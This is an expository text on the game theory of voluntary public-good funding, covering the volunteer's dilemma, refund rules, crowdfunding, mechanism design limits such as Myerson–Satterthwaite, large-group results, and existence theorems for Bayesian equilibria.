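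The volunteer's dilemma with private costs between 0 and 2 shows why players delay. When Ann and Ben had a single chance to act, each did so at any cost up to 2/3. Now suppose that they can act today or tomorrow, that one act by either of them is enough, and that benefits and costs tomorrow are discounted by 10%. Today's cutoff falls to 1/3. At a cost of 1/3, acting today brings 2/3. Waiting brings 1 if the other acts today, which has probability 1/6, and otherwise 0.9 times 2/3 from acting tomorrow, so it also brings 2/3 on average.

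If nobody acts today, each neighbour learns that the other's cost is above 1/3. Each is then less hopeful that the other will do the job, and will do it tomorrow if their own cost is below 3/4. The probability that someone does the job is 31% today and 61% by the end of tomorrow, compared with 56% when there was only one chance. About half of the successes therefore come on the second day. Both neighbours are still slightly better off on average with two days (0.467 each, against 0.444), because a neighbour can step in after seeing that nobody else has.

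A person can also wait to hide a low cost. Suppose two people face a separate job on each of two days, with the same costs on both days and no discounting. Someone who acts on the first day reveals a low cost, and if the other person did not act, there is an equilibrium in which the one who acted also does the second job. Someone who waits appears to have a high cost, which makes the other person more willing to act on the second day. The cost cutoff for acting on the first day is therefore 0.593, below the 0.667 for a single job.

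### An auction in which nobody wants to be last

Donors competing to go first can stop a project from being funded. Yılmaz, in *Auctioning a Discrete Public Good under Incomplete Information*, studied a project that costs more than one donor's highest possible value but less than two donors' highest values combined. An auctioneer raises a price from zero, and each of the two donors sees when the other drops out. Both pay their drop-out prices if these together cover the cost, and otherwise nobody pays. In every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the project goes ahead with probability zero.

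Suppose that the project costs 1.20 and that values lie between 0 and 1. If Ann drops out at 0.50, Ben must stay in until 0.70 for the project to be funded, and he will do so if it is worth at least that much to him. The first to leave pays the smaller share. If both planned to leave at 0.50, a random draw would decide who counted as first, and the other would have to pay 0.70. Either could avoid the draw by leaving just before 0.50, which would barely reduce the chance of funding. The same reasoning applies at each lower price, until leaving first means offering no more than 0.20. The other bidder would then have to pay at least 1, and no bidder values the project at more than that.

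Yılmaz extends the result to any number of bidders when the project needs all of them. With two bidders, it also holds if the auction stops as soon as one drops out and the other then decides whether to pay the rest.

Visible pledges alone do not cause this failure. Suppose values are uniform, Ann must pledge first, and pledges are refunded if the project fails. If she pledges x, Ben completes the project with probability x − 0.20, so her expected gain is (v − x)(x − 0.20), and her best pledge is halfway between 0.20 and her value v. The project goes ahead 16% of the time, as often as under equal shares in the simultaneous game. The fixed order also removes the problem of choosing among many equilibria, because each of Ann's types has a single best pledge.

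However, the first donor expects to gain twice as much as the second. In the auction, nobody is assigned the first position, so the bidders undercut each other for it until no gain is left to share.

In a dissertation on subscription games with private values and an unknown cost, Peng (2014) found that two donors pledge less in total, on average, when they pledge in sequence than when they pledge simultaneously, and that the first donor gives less than the second. With values uniform between 0 and 1 and a cost uniform between 0 and 2, the first donor pledges 0.083 on average and the second 0.213, for a total of 0.296, compared with 0.343 for simultaneous pledges. Unlike when the cost is known, a first donor who pledges little doesn't risk making the project impossible, and the second donor makes up part of the difference.

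### Crowdfunding and running totals

All-or-nothing crowdfunding has the refund rule of a subscription game, but pledges arrive over days or weeks while everyone can see the total. Backers often receive the product they helped to finance, which makes it partly a club good (one that outsiders cannot use), so free riding is less of a problem than the fear that too few others will join.

*Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games* (Chang, 2020) analyses a club good whose contributors have private types and can act over several rounds. If contributions are binding, high types commit early to encourage low types to contribute. If early announcements are not binding, low types announce that they will contribute but may drop out when the total looks too low. With enough rounds, non-binding announcements can support an ex post efficient outcome, which no equilibrium achieved in the simultaneous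 fund drive with a continuous range of values. This result depends on excluding people who do not pay, which a public radio station cannot do.

A running total can help even when nobody can be excluded from the public good. In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, donors know each other's preferences but see only the total after each period. If their preferences are similar, they are patient enough and many periods remain, they bring the project close to completion in some perfect Bayesian equilibria. Donors can give in instalments and stop if the total falls behind, so anyone who holds back risks losing the others' later gifts.

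Ellman and Hurkens (2026), in *Crowdfunding with Sequential Moves and Costly Common Value Signals*, study investment crowdfunding for a project that is worth the same to every backer. Backers differ only in what they know about its quality, and each can pay to learn more. Having them decide in sequence rather than simultaneously can raise welfare but not profit, so the entrepreneur has no profit motive to choose a sequential campaign, even though it could serve backers best.

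When donors do not know a project's quality, a large first gift can be evidence that the project is good, so it can persuade others to give more. If instead donors know the quality and differ only in how much they care about the project, a large first gift shows only that the first donor cares, which gives later donors no reason to value the project more. Barbieri and Malueg note that most research on leading gifts assumes the first case, whereas Bag and Roy assume the second.

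Laboratory evidence favours sequential contributions for projects with a funding threshold. Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025), in *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams*, compared sequential with simultaneous contributions in groups where one member, like a major donor or lead investor, could contribute much more than the rest. Sequential contributions did significantly better, and the best position for the large contributor depended on the group. Going first worked best when the others were disorganised, because it focused their attention. This benefit comes from coordination, which Marks and Croson's groups failed to achieve even when they knew everyone's values. The benefit is absent from Varian's model, where any dollar buys a little more of the good.

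## The best any funding rule can do with private values

Refunds and the order of pledging change how often a fund drive succeeds. But when two donors' values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the project costs 1, none of the equilibria worked out above funds more than half of the worthwhile projects. Part of that loss may come from the rules of the drive, and part from private information, which is present under any rule. To separate the two, theorists study how well the best possible rule could do.

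The organiser could choose from countless rules, such as holding an auction, allowing several rounds, passing messages between donors or drawing lots. A result called the revelation principle makes the search for the best one manageable.

### Rules that simply ask

The *revelation principle* states that any result a rule achieves in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium can also be achieved by a rule that asks all players for their types and gives them no reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain how to construct the second rule from the first. The organiser asks each player for their value in confidence, works out what a player with that value would do in the first rule's equilibrium, and does it on their behalf.

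In the increasing equilibrium of the fund drive, a donor with value v pledges 1/6 + v/2. If Ann reports 0.9 and Ben reports 0.5, the organiser enters pledges of 0.617 and 0.417 for them. These total more than 1, so the project goes ahead. If Ann reported 0.7 instead, the organiser would pledge 0.517 for her. She could have pledged that amount herself in the original drive, where the equilibrium pledge was her best choice, so lying cannot help her.

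To find the best equilibrium that any rule can achieve, we therefore only need to search among rules under which people report their values and honest reporting is an equilibrium. The revelation principle does not guarantee that people will play the honest equilibrium, since such a rule may have other equilibria.

### An efficient rule that some donors would refuse

Economists already knew of rules that make reporting honestly each person's best choice, whatever the others report. These rules pay each person the total gain that the decision brings to everyone else, minus an amount that the person's own report cannot affect. Everybody then wants the decision that is best for the group. But the payments generally do not add up to zero, so someone outside the group has to cover a deficit or take away a surplus.

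This problem disappears if honesty only has to be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, as d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979). Their rule replaces the others' actual gain with their expected gain. Let Eᵢ(aᵢ) be what everyone except i can expect to gain in total if i reports aᵢ and the others are honest. After the efficient decision, person i receives

tᵢ = Eᵢ(aᵢ) − (the average of Eⱼ(aⱼ) over everyone else).

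The organiser pays each person i the amount Eᵢ and collects it in equal parts from the others, so the transfers always add up to zero. Honesty is an equilibrium because i's report affects i's expected payoff only through i's expected gain from the decision and Eᵢ. These add up to the group's expected gain, which the efficient decision maximises when i reports truthfully. The formula assumes that a person's type carries no information about the others' types. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that, when each person has finitely many possible types, an efficient, balanced rule also exists under a weaker condition on beliefs.

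In the fund drive, suppose that the project goes ahead whenever the reports total at least 1, and that each donor pays half the cost plus or minus the transfer. If Ann reports a, Ben's expected gain is a(1 − a)/2, which averages 1/12 over her possible values. If her true value is v, she therefore expects

(v − 1/2)a + a(1 − a)/2 − 1/12 = va − a²/2 − 1/12,

which is largest at a = v. The rule funds every worthwhile project and nothing else, and the payments exactly cover the cost.

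With honest reports, however, her expected gain is v²/2 − 1/12. This is negative for values below about 0.41, so about 41% of donors would do better to stay out. For example, if Ann's value is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.3, the project goes ahead, she pays 0.56, and he pays 0.44, which is more than the project is worth to him.

This matters when donors can refuse after learning their values. Before they learn them, each expects to gain 1/12, so all would agree to take part. A government can also impose the rule as a tax. Donors to a fund drive, however, usually know their values already and are free to refuse.

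### The price of voluntary participation

A rule is voluntary in this sense if every type expects to gain at least as much by taking part as by staying out. Myerson and Satterthwaite studied this requirement in a sale between one seller and one buyer, and the two-donor fund drive is the same problem. Ann corresponds to a seller whose cost is 1 minus her value, and Ben corresponds to the buyer. A sale is worthwhile when Ben's value is at least Ann's cost, which means that the two donors' values total at least 1. The price is Ben's share of the project's cost. If it is 0.6, Ann pays the other 0.4 and gains her value minus 0.4, which is what a seller with her cost would gain from a price of 0.6. Ann's cost is uniformly distributed when her value is, so their results for uniform values apply directly.

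Under any honest rule, Ann's expected gain rises with her value at a rate equal to the chance that the project goes ahead. If it rose more slowly, a donor could gain by reporting a slightly lower value. Under the efficient rule, that chance is v, so a donor of value v must expect v²/2 more than a donor of value 0. This extra gain averages 1/6 per donor, or 1/3 for both, but the project's expected net benefit is only 1/6. An efficient rule therefore falls short by 1/6, however it sets payments, unless low-value donors expect to lose money. The 1979 rule splits this shortfall equally, so a donor of value 0 expects to lose 1/12.

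Myerson and Satterthwaite prove the impossibility for all distributions with positive density on overlapping ranges. In the fund drive, the ranges overlap whenever the project is sometimes worth building and sometimes not. The theorem does not apply if values can take only a few levels, which is why the subscription game with values of 0 or 1 could be efficient. According to *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026), Green and Laffont proved an earlier version in 1977 for rules under which each person must do best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

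A sponsor could close the gap with a subsidy that averages 1/6, but the amount needed in any one drive depends on what the donors pay. Suppose each donor pays the lowest value they could have reported and still got the project built, given the other's report. Ann then pays 1 − v₂ and Ben pays 1 − v₁, where v₁ is Ann's value and v₂ is Ben's. If both values are 1, neither donor pays anything, and the sponsor covers the whole cost of 1.

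Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, show how to cut this worst case to 1/4 for uniform values while keeping honesty each donor's best choice whatever the other reports. In the fund drive, their rule adds max(b − 1/2, 0) − 1/8 to Ann's payment, where b is Ben's value, and treats Ben likewise. Ann cannot influence this charge, which averages zero. Each donor now pays 0.375 when both values are 1 and receives 0.125 when both are 0, even though the project is not built in that case. If honesty only has to be an equilibrium, the sponsor can pay a flat 1/6, enough to give each donor 1/12 on top of the 1979 rule.

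### The best rule without a subsidy

Without a sponsor, the donors have to give up some worthwhile projects. Whenever a rule funds the project for a donor with value x, it must also raise the expected gain of every donor with a higher value, and those donors make up a share 1 − x of the total. On average across funded cases, Ann and Ben must therefore keep at least (1 − v₁) + (1 − v₂). The project yields only v₁ + v₂ − 1, so the budget balances only if v₁ + v₂ averages at least 3/2 in those cases, but under the efficient rule it averages 4/3.

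Dropping the projects with the smallest net benefit raises this average with the least loss of benefit. If the rule funds a project only when v₁ + v₂ is at least 1 + s, the net benefit of the funded projects is (1 − s)²(1 + 2s)/6, and the donors must keep (1 − s)³/3. The two are equal at s = 1/4, so the best voluntary rule that balances its budget funds the project only if v₁ + v₂ is at least 5/4.

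| Rule | When the project goes ahead | Chance | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, but with a subsidy or forced participation | Values total at least 1 | 50% | 0.167 |
| Best voluntary rule with a balanced budget | Values total at least 5/4 | 28% | 0.141 |
| Equal shares | Both values at least 1/2 | 25% | 0.125 |
| Pledge 1/6 + v/2 | Values total at least 4/3 | 22% | 0.123, of which the provider keeps 0.025 |

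Most of the shortfall under equal shares is therefore unavoidable. Equal shares miss a worthwhile project in 25% of drives, and the best rule misses one in 22%. Equal shares lose 0.042 of net benefit per drive, and the best rule loses about five eighths as much. Equal shares meet the condition that a funded project's total value averages 3/2, but they fund some projects with almost no net benefit and turn down better ones.

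The fund drive can reach the limit if the organiser returns half of any excess pledges to each donor. This rule corresponds to a sale studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, in which buyer and seller each name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In the fund drive, the strategies they found become a pledge of 1/12 + 2v/3, and two such pledges total at least 1 exactly when the values total at least 5/4. A donor with a value of 0.9 pledges 0.683 instead of 0.617, because overshooting costs less when half of the excess comes back. Myerson and Satterthwaite conclude that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game does better with these values.

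Returning the excess does not solve the problem of choosing an equilibrium, because equal shares and pledging nothing are both still equilibria of the modified drive.

A profit-seeking provider would restrict funding further. Myerson and Satterthwaite's results for a broker who controls the sale imply that the donors' values must then total at least 3/2. This gives a 12.5% chance of funding, the same as with Barbieri and Malueg's profit-seeking provider when the true cost is 1.

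### When the group is large

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied decisions that need everybody's agreement. They proved that if people's values are private and independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group agrees to an efficient proposal falls to zero as the group grows, although chance differences between its members average out. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the proposal is efficient.

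This follows from the same reasoning as the two-donor limit. With uniform values, the most that a voluntary rule can collect from a donor with value v, averaged over the cases in which the project goes ahead, is v minus the 1 − v that the donor must keep, or 2v − 1. Summed over n donors, this is twice the amount by which their total value exceeds its average of n/2. A rule can therefore raise money only by turning the project down when the total is low. In a large group the total is rarely far from its average, so nearly every donor knows that their own report will not change the decision and has no reason to report a high value.

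A voluntary rule can therefore raise at most about 0.23√n on average. That is 2.3 from 100 donors, for a project worth 50 to them, and 23 from 10,000 donors, for a project worth 5,000.

The effect on funding depends on how the cost grows with the number of people. The table gives the probability that the project goes ahead under the best voluntary rule with a balanced budget, when values are uniformly distributed. The figures for 10 and 100 people use a normal approximation. The project is worth building 87.5% of the time with two people, and almost always with 10 or 100.

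| People | Cost fixed at 0.5 | Cost of 0.25 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 85% | 21% |
| 100 | 96% | Below 0.01% |

Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, show that a large group's ability to fund a public good voluntarily depends on how fast the cost grows with the number of people, n. If the cost grows faster than √n, the probability of provision goes to zero as n grows under every rule that gives people a reason to report their values truthfully, lets them opt out, and covers the cost on average. If the cost grows more slowly, they construct a rule under which the probability goes to one. A lighthouse costs the same however many ships pass it, so a larger group can fund it more easily. A sewer system whose cost rises in proportion to the number of houses becomes impossible to fund voluntarily as the group grows.

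One rule builds the project if the total of the reported values exceeds its expected value minus an allowance. Each donor then pays the lowest value they could have reported and still had the project built. If the allowance is too large, the project almost always goes ahead, but hardly anyone's report affects the decision, so hardly anyone pays. If it is too small, the rule rejects too many good projects. An allowance that grows slightly faster than √n, where n is the number of donors, avoids both problems. The organiser needs to know only the average value, whereas the best rule generally requires the whole distribution of values.

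A group that can force its members to pay does not have to reward high-value people for honesty. Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, assume two possible types, a fixed-cost project and one unit of money per person. They show that interim incentive efficient rules can always decide by a vote. For some ways of weighing the two types' welfare, a lottery with equal chances can then pick who pays. Suppose 100 people vote on a project costing 25 units and, if it passes, a lottery picks 25 of them to pay one unit each. Each person then expects to pay 0.25 however they voted, so people vote yes if the project is worth more than that to them. The more the planner wants to shift the cost onto those who value the project highly, the more yes votes the rule requires.

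Ledyard and Palfrey's analysis reproduces the collapse when people may refuse the draft. In a large group, the project goes ahead only if everybody knows that even the low type would accept an equal chance of paying. In the example, this requires the low type to value the project at 0.25 or more.

### Beliefs that nobody can check

These rules require the organiser to know what donors believe about one another. The 1979 formula pays Ann the gain Ben can expect from her report. The organiser calculates that gain from a distribution of Ben's value that Ann is assumed to share. Suppose the organiser assumes uniform values, but Ann thinks Ben's value is probably high, with a chance of x² that it is below x. Her best report at a value of v is then 1 − 1/(4v), or zero if that is negative. At 0.9 she reports 0.72, and at 0.3 she reports 0.17. The rule no longer funds every worthwhile project, and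 nobody can detect this from the reports.

Equal shares do not have this weakness, because Ann's honest report is best whatever she believes about Ben. For an organiser who is unsure of donors' beliefs, that may matter more than the gap between 0.125 and 0.141.

Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, drops the requirement that participation be voluntary and lets values depend on a common shock, such as a recession, that nobody observes. A generalised version of the 1979 rule is still efficient and balanced if the organiser knows the probabilities. But he proves that with more than two people, no efficient and balanced rule that treats everybody alike can make honesty an equilibrium for every distribution of values.

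An example with three people, a project that costs 12, and possible values of 0, 2 and 11 illustrates the proof. Under the efficient rule, the project is built if one person values it at 11 and another values it at 2 or 11.

Suppose first that values of 11 are almost certain. Anyone who expects both others to report 11 knows that the project will go ahead whatever they report themselves. Their payment therefore cannot depend on their own report, or they would choose the report with the lowest payment. When all three report 11, each pays 4 by symmetry and balance, so someone who reports 0 while the others report 11 also pays 4.

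Now suppose that values of 0 are almost certain. If the others have 11 and 0, a person with a value of 2 decides whether the project goes ahead, and would report 0 if the charge were above 2. A person with a value of 11 could report 2 in the same situation and still get the project, so they cannot be charged more than 2 either. With values of 11, 11 and 0, the payments are at most 2, 2 and 4, which total 8, short of the 12 needed. The same rule has to work for both distributions, so it cannot balance the budget.

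Hellwig also shows that this imbalance becomes unimportant in large groups. He considers a rule that never runs a deficit and charges people more than an equal share only if their report changes the decision. When the cost grows in proportion to the group, the rule's surplus tends to zero because such reports become rare. Large groups are therefore easy to handle when payment is compulsory, since people have no reason to lie about a decision they cannot change. When payment is voluntary, the same lack of influence makes the problem hopeless, because it leaves people with no reason to pay.

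If people's values are correlated, efficiency, voluntary participation and a balanced budget can also be compatible, at least in theory. The organiser can check Ann's report against Ben's and reward her when they agree. Xi and Xie cite Kosenok and Severinov (2008) for this result. But the organiser must know the exact joint distribution of values, and Hellwig notes that such rules tend to be highly sensitive to errors in it.

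Organisers can also plan for the worst case instead of relying on beliefs about people's values. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, studies a seller who protects against the worst outcome, then the next worst, and so on. This approach leads to efficient outcomes in simple sales and auctions, but to inefficient ones when a profit-maximising provider supplies a public good. When many people have high values, no single one of them affects the decision, so the provider can charge them no more than people with low values. To collect more from them, the provider cuts back provision when fewer people have high values. As the group grows, with the cost per person held constant, the good has an appreciable chance of going ahead only if nearly everyone values it highly.

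### No organiser at all

Every rule in this section needs an authority that can commit to it, but countries that jointly pay for disease control have none above them. In *Common agency and public good provision under asymmetric information*, each contributor instead offers a payment schedule to an agent, who then chooses how much of the good to produce.

Suppose each of two contributors values a unit of the good at an amount drawn uniformly between 1 and 2, and producing q units costs q²/2. The efficient quantity is the sum of the two values. In equilibrium, the agent produces 1.5 times that sum, minus 2.

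| Value of a unit to each contributor | Efficient quantity | Equilibrium quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |

Unlike ordinary free riding, this loss arises because the agent learns the contributors' values from their offers and has no reason to report them truthfully. The agent could tell Ann that Ben has offered little and that she must pay more. To make that claim less profitable, Ann offers less for each extra unit than it is worth to her. With values of 1.5 each, both contributors offer 1.25 for the last unit, and the agent keeps a profit of about 0.19.

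The outcome in this example is interim incentive efficient because the inverse hazard rate, (1 − F(v))/f(v), is linear for uniform values. Where it is curved, an uninformed organiser could improve on the contributors' offers. Martimort and Moreira also assume that contributors can exclude anyone who does not pay, so their result does not cover goods, such as clean air, that people can enjoy without contributing.

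## When an equilibrium exists

Nearly every equilibrium so far came from guessing a form, such as a cutoff or a straight line, and checking that nobody gains by departing from it. If no guess works, the game may have an equilibrium of some other form, or none. Existence theorems can settle whether one exists, usually without finding it.

### Finitely many types and contributions

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players may randomise. The theorem also covers Bayesian games with finitely many types and contributions, because each type can be treated as a separate player, as Selten suggested. For example, a game with three donors who each have ten possible values becomes a game with thirty players.

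Some of these games have only a mixed equilibrium. Suppose a street lamp costs 0.5 and Ann and Ben can each pay for one. Ben gets a benefit of 1 from a single lamp and nothing more from a second, while Ann gets a benefit of 1 only if there are two. Ann wants to pay exactly when Ben does, and Ben wants to pay exactly when Ann does not, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each pays with probability one half.

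Donors give whole cents out of limited funds, so the existence theorem for finite games arguably covers every real fund drive. Theorists still prefer continuous values, because a formula such as 1/6 + v/2 is easier to handle than a long list of cases, but they then need other theorems to show that an equilibrium exists.

### A continuum of types

With continuous types, a strategy is a function, and a sequence of functions may not converge. Suppose Ann and Ben see the same number between 0 and 1, and both give if its k-th binary digit is 1. For every k, each gives half of the time, and they always make the same choice. As k grows, the rule switches between giving and not giving over ever smaller intervals, and the natural limit is for each to toss a coin. But two separate coins agree only half of the time, so payoffs that depend on giving together jump in the limit. Proofs of existence fail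 when this can happen.

Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber gave a condition in 1985 that restricts how players' types can be correlated. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2026) restates it under its usual name, *absolute continuity of information*. Any set of type combinations that would have probability zero if players' types were drawn independently must also have probability zero under the actual prior. Independent values satisfy the condition, and so do correlated values with a joint density. Two continuously distributed values that are always equal violate it, because all the probability lies on the diagonal of the unit square, which has no area. Even a 1% chance that two continuously distributed values are exactly equal violates it.

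If the condition holds and payoffs change continuously with contributions, an equilibrium exists, though it may be mixed. Athey (2001) reports in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria* that Milgrom and Weber also obtained pure equilibria under stricter assumptions. They assumed that players choose from finitely many contributions, that no single type has positive probability, that any correlation between types comes from a common state with finitely many values, and that each player's payoff does not depend directly on the others' types.

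The lamp example shows why correlation matters. Suppose Ann and Ben each see a number unrelated to the lamps. If the numbers are independent and uniform, each can pay when their number is below one half, which looks like a coin toss to the other. In an example by Radner and Rosenthal from 1982, the pair of numbers is uniform over the triangle in which Ann's is at most Ben's. Players with the same best replies as Ann and Ben then have no pure equilibrium, because each player can infer something from their number about the other's, and so about what the other will do. The mixed equilibrium still exists, since both can ignore the numbers and toss coins.

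Replacing a continuum with a fine grid does not always avoid these problems. Carbonell-Nicolau (2021) shows that, even when payoffs are continuous in actions, equilibria of increasingly fine finite versions of a game can converge to something that is not a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The limit is a "communication equilibrium", in which players may behave as if a mediator had heard their types and advised each of them privately. For games with finitely many actions, however, Huang and Zhu (2021) prove in *Convergence of Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Infinite Bayesian Games under Discretization* that if payoffs and the prior vary continuously with types, an equilibrium exists, and some sequence of finite versions has equilibria that converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

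### Strategies that rise with type

Athey avoids the rapidly switching rules by considering only strategies in which a player's action never falls as their type rises. Her *single crossing condition* is that, when the other players use such strategies, if switching to a larger action benefits one type, it also benefits every higher type. If this condition holds, there are finitely many actions, and types have a joint density, then a pure equilibrium in such strategies exists.

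Her proof describes each strategy by the types at which it jumps, so a donor who can give 0, 5 or 10 dollars needs only two numbers. The condition ensures that the average of any two optimal lists of jump points is also optimal, so a standard fixed-point theorem applies. If payoffs are continuous, she then takes finer and finer grids of possible contributions. Any sequence of rising functions within fixed bounds has a subsequence that converges, unlike the sequence of rules based on binary digits.

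A fund drive with independent private values satisfies the condition. If Ann raises her pledge from x to y, the chance of success goes from P(x) to P(y), and her expected gain with refunds changes by

v[P(y) − P(x)] − [yP(y) − xP(x)].

A larger pledge never lowers the chance of success, so this change grows with v. Without refunds the second bracket becomes y − x, but the conclusion is the same. Any fund drive with pledges in whole cents therefore has a pure equilibrium in which each person's pledge never falls as their value rises.

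David McAdams extended the theorem in 2003 to types and actions with several components. Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, generalised both results. If two strategies are best replies, a strategy that follows one for some types and the other for the rest is also a best reply. A player can therefore move gradually from any best reply to any other, and this is the only property of the set of best replies that a more powerful fixed-point theorem requires. Reny still assumes that payoffs are continuous and that a player facing rising strategies has a rising best reply. Donors with both a private value and a private spending cap fit this framework, since a higher value and a higher cap both favour a larger pledge.

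The existence argument also works when incomes are private, even if gifts can be any amount. With the payoff x·√G, for example, an extra dollar of income makes giving more attractive, and the payoff is continuous, so there is an equilibrium in which gifts never fall as income rises. Barbieri and Malueg's uniqueness proof does not cover this payoff.

### Payoffs that jump

Existence is harder to prove for a fixed-cost project when people can pledge any amount. If Ann and Ben each pledge exactly half the cost, the project goes ahead, but if Ben pledges a fraction of a cent less, it fails and Ann's payoff drops abruptly. Athey proves a separate theorem for auctions, which have similar jumps, by showing that no single bid keeps a positive probability as the grid of bids becomes finer. Her argument does not apply to fund drives, because an auction rewards the highest bidders, whereas a fund drive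 succeeds or fails for everybody together. Under equal shares, a whole range of types also pledges the same amount, so that pledge has positive probability.

Oriol Carbonell-Nicolau and Richard McLean published a theorem in 2018 that allows payoffs to jump. In Kojevnikov and Song's version, an equilibrium exists, possibly in mixed strategies, if the prior satisfies Milgrom and Weber's condition and payoffs meet two requirements. First, at the exact point of a jump, a player's payoff must take the higher of the two levels. Second, payoffs must be *uniformly payoff secure*, which means that for any strategy a player has another that does almost as well even if the others' contributions shift slightly.

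Kojevnikov and Song use the contribution game of Menezes and colleagues as an example of the first requirement, which holds because the project is built even when contributions exactly equal its cost. The second requirement also holds, because a donor can guard against slightly smaller gifts from the others by giving slightly more. A donor who is already giving almost everything the project is worth to them has almost nothing to gain from the project and can safely give nothing.

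With refunds, pledges above a donor's own value are a problem because the donor's payoff drops from zero to a loss when total pledges reach the cost. Such pledges never help the donor, so we can exclude them by letting each donor choose a percentage of their value, from 0 to 100. Both requirements then hold, so the theorem also covers the subscription game.

*Carathéodory-type selection and random fixed point theorems for discontinuous correspondences* (2025) proves another existence theorem that does not require continuous payoffs. It treats a Bayesian game as a separate ordinary game for each state of the world and selects an equilibrium from each.

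| Theorem | Types | Payoffs | Equilibrium | Fixed-cost projects it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash and Harsanyi | Finitely many | Any | Possibly mixed | Whole-cent pledges, finitely many values |
| Milgrom and Weber | Limited correlation | Continuous in contributions | Possibly mixed | Whole-cent pledges |
| Athey | One number per player | Continuous, single crossing | Pure, rising with type | Whole-cent pledges, independent values |
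| McAdams; Reny | Several components | Continuous, some best reply rises with type | Pure, rising with type | Whole-cent pledges, independent values and caps |
| Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean | Limited correlation | May jump | Possibly mixed | Pledges of any size |

### Whether anybody gives

For many funding games, these theorems aren't needed to show that an equilibrium exists. If the project costs more than any one donor would pay, it is an equilibrium for everybody to give nothing, with or without refunds. The useful question is then whether there is also an equilibrium with positive gifts.

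With refunds, an equilibrium exists for any number of donors if their values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution and the cost c is between the highest possible value and twice that value. In this equilibrium, each donor pledges c/2 if their value is at least some cutoff and nothing otherwise, so two pledges are enough to fund the project. With two donors, the cutoff is c/2, as under equal shares.

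With more donors, someone whose value is at the cutoff must gain equally from pledging and from waiting for two others to pay. If the cutoff were c/2, that person would gain nothing by pledging but would sometimes get the project free by waiting. If the cutoff were close to the highest possible value, hardly anyone would pledge. Finding one partner would then be far likelier than finding two people to free ride on, so pledging would be better. The two gains are equal at a cutoff somewhere in between. In the earlier example with three donors, uniform values and a cost of 1, that cutoff is 0.64.

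Equal shares among all donors are a less dependable equilibrium. If three donors are each meant to pledge a third of a cost of 1, one who values the project at 1 may prefer to pledge two thirds in case another pledges nothing. This raises that donor's expected payoff whenever fewer than two thirds of donors have values of at least 1/3, so equal shares are then not an equilibrium.

Without refunds, there may be no equilibrium with positive gifts, as the collapse result for uniform values showed. A general existence theorem cannot establish whether such an equilibrium exists, because the equilibrium it guarantees may be the one without gifts.

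A small change to the model makes existence informative again, but only with refunds. Suppose the project costs 1.2, values are uniform between 0 and 1, and each donor has a small chance e of being a habitual giver who always pledges 0.6. If Ann values the project at v > 0.6, pledging 0.6 earns her at least (v − 0.6)e, while pledging nothing earns her zero, because Ben never pays for the project alone. So in every equilibrium, some donors who are not habitual givers also pledge. Without refunds, if only habitual givers give, pledging 0.6 earns Ann ve − 0.6, which is a loss when e is small, so there is still an equilibrium in which everyone else gives nothing.

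### Doubts about the common prior

Most of these theorems assume a common prior. Kojevnikov and Song cite Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul, who argued in the late 1990s that the assumption is neither plausible nor meaningful as a description of what players know and believe. In a town's fund drive, for example, there was never a time when the donors knew the distribution of everyone's income but not their own income. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, report a widely accepted view that the chance move assigning players their information is a fiction, useful for working out what they will do once they have that information.

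Defenders of the common-prior assumption can point to the results that depend on it, such as Robert Aumann's agreement theorem and its extensions. In games with finitely many types, people will accept bets against each other only if they lack a common prior. The assumption attributes every disagreement to a difference in information. If Ann thinks that Ben is probably rich and Ben's neighbour thinks that he is probably poor, one of them must have seen something that the other has not. Critics doubt that all disagreements arise this way.

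The dispute does not affect existence when there are finitely many types, because each type can be treated as a separate player with its own beliefs, and Nash's theorem does not depend on where those beliefs came from. Simon's *Games of incomplete information, ergodic theory, and the measurability of equilibria* (2003) extends this result to countably many types with finitely many actions and bounded payoffs. Difficulties arise with a continuum of types.

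### Volunteers who disagree

Kojevnikov and Song replace the common prior with *absolute continuity of beliefs*. This condition requires a single benchmark distribution, with independent types, such that any event with zero probability under the benchmark also has zero probability under the beliefs of every type of every player. Players can disagree about the probabilities of all other events. When there are countably many types, such a benchmark always exists.

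The existence proof turns the game into one with a common prior. Suppose Ann's cost of volunteering is 0.5, and she thinks Ben's cost follows a normal distribution centred on hers, with a standard deviation of 1 and cut off at 0 and 2. Compared with a uniform benchmark distribution from 0 to 2, she thinks a cost of 0.5 for Ben is 1.28 times as likely and a cost of 1.9 about half as likely. The proof replaces her belief with the benchmark and multiplies her payoffs at each possible cost for Ben by the corresponding ratio, so her expected payoff from every action stays the same.

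Existence theorems for games with a common prior then apply, but the equilibria they give may prescribe a bad action for a set of types that has probability zero under the benchmark. Kojevnikov and Song give those types a best reply instead, which changes nobody else's behaviour because nobody believes that those types occur. They conclude that an equilibrium exists if payoffs are continuous in actions, or if any jumps in payoffs meet the two requirements above.

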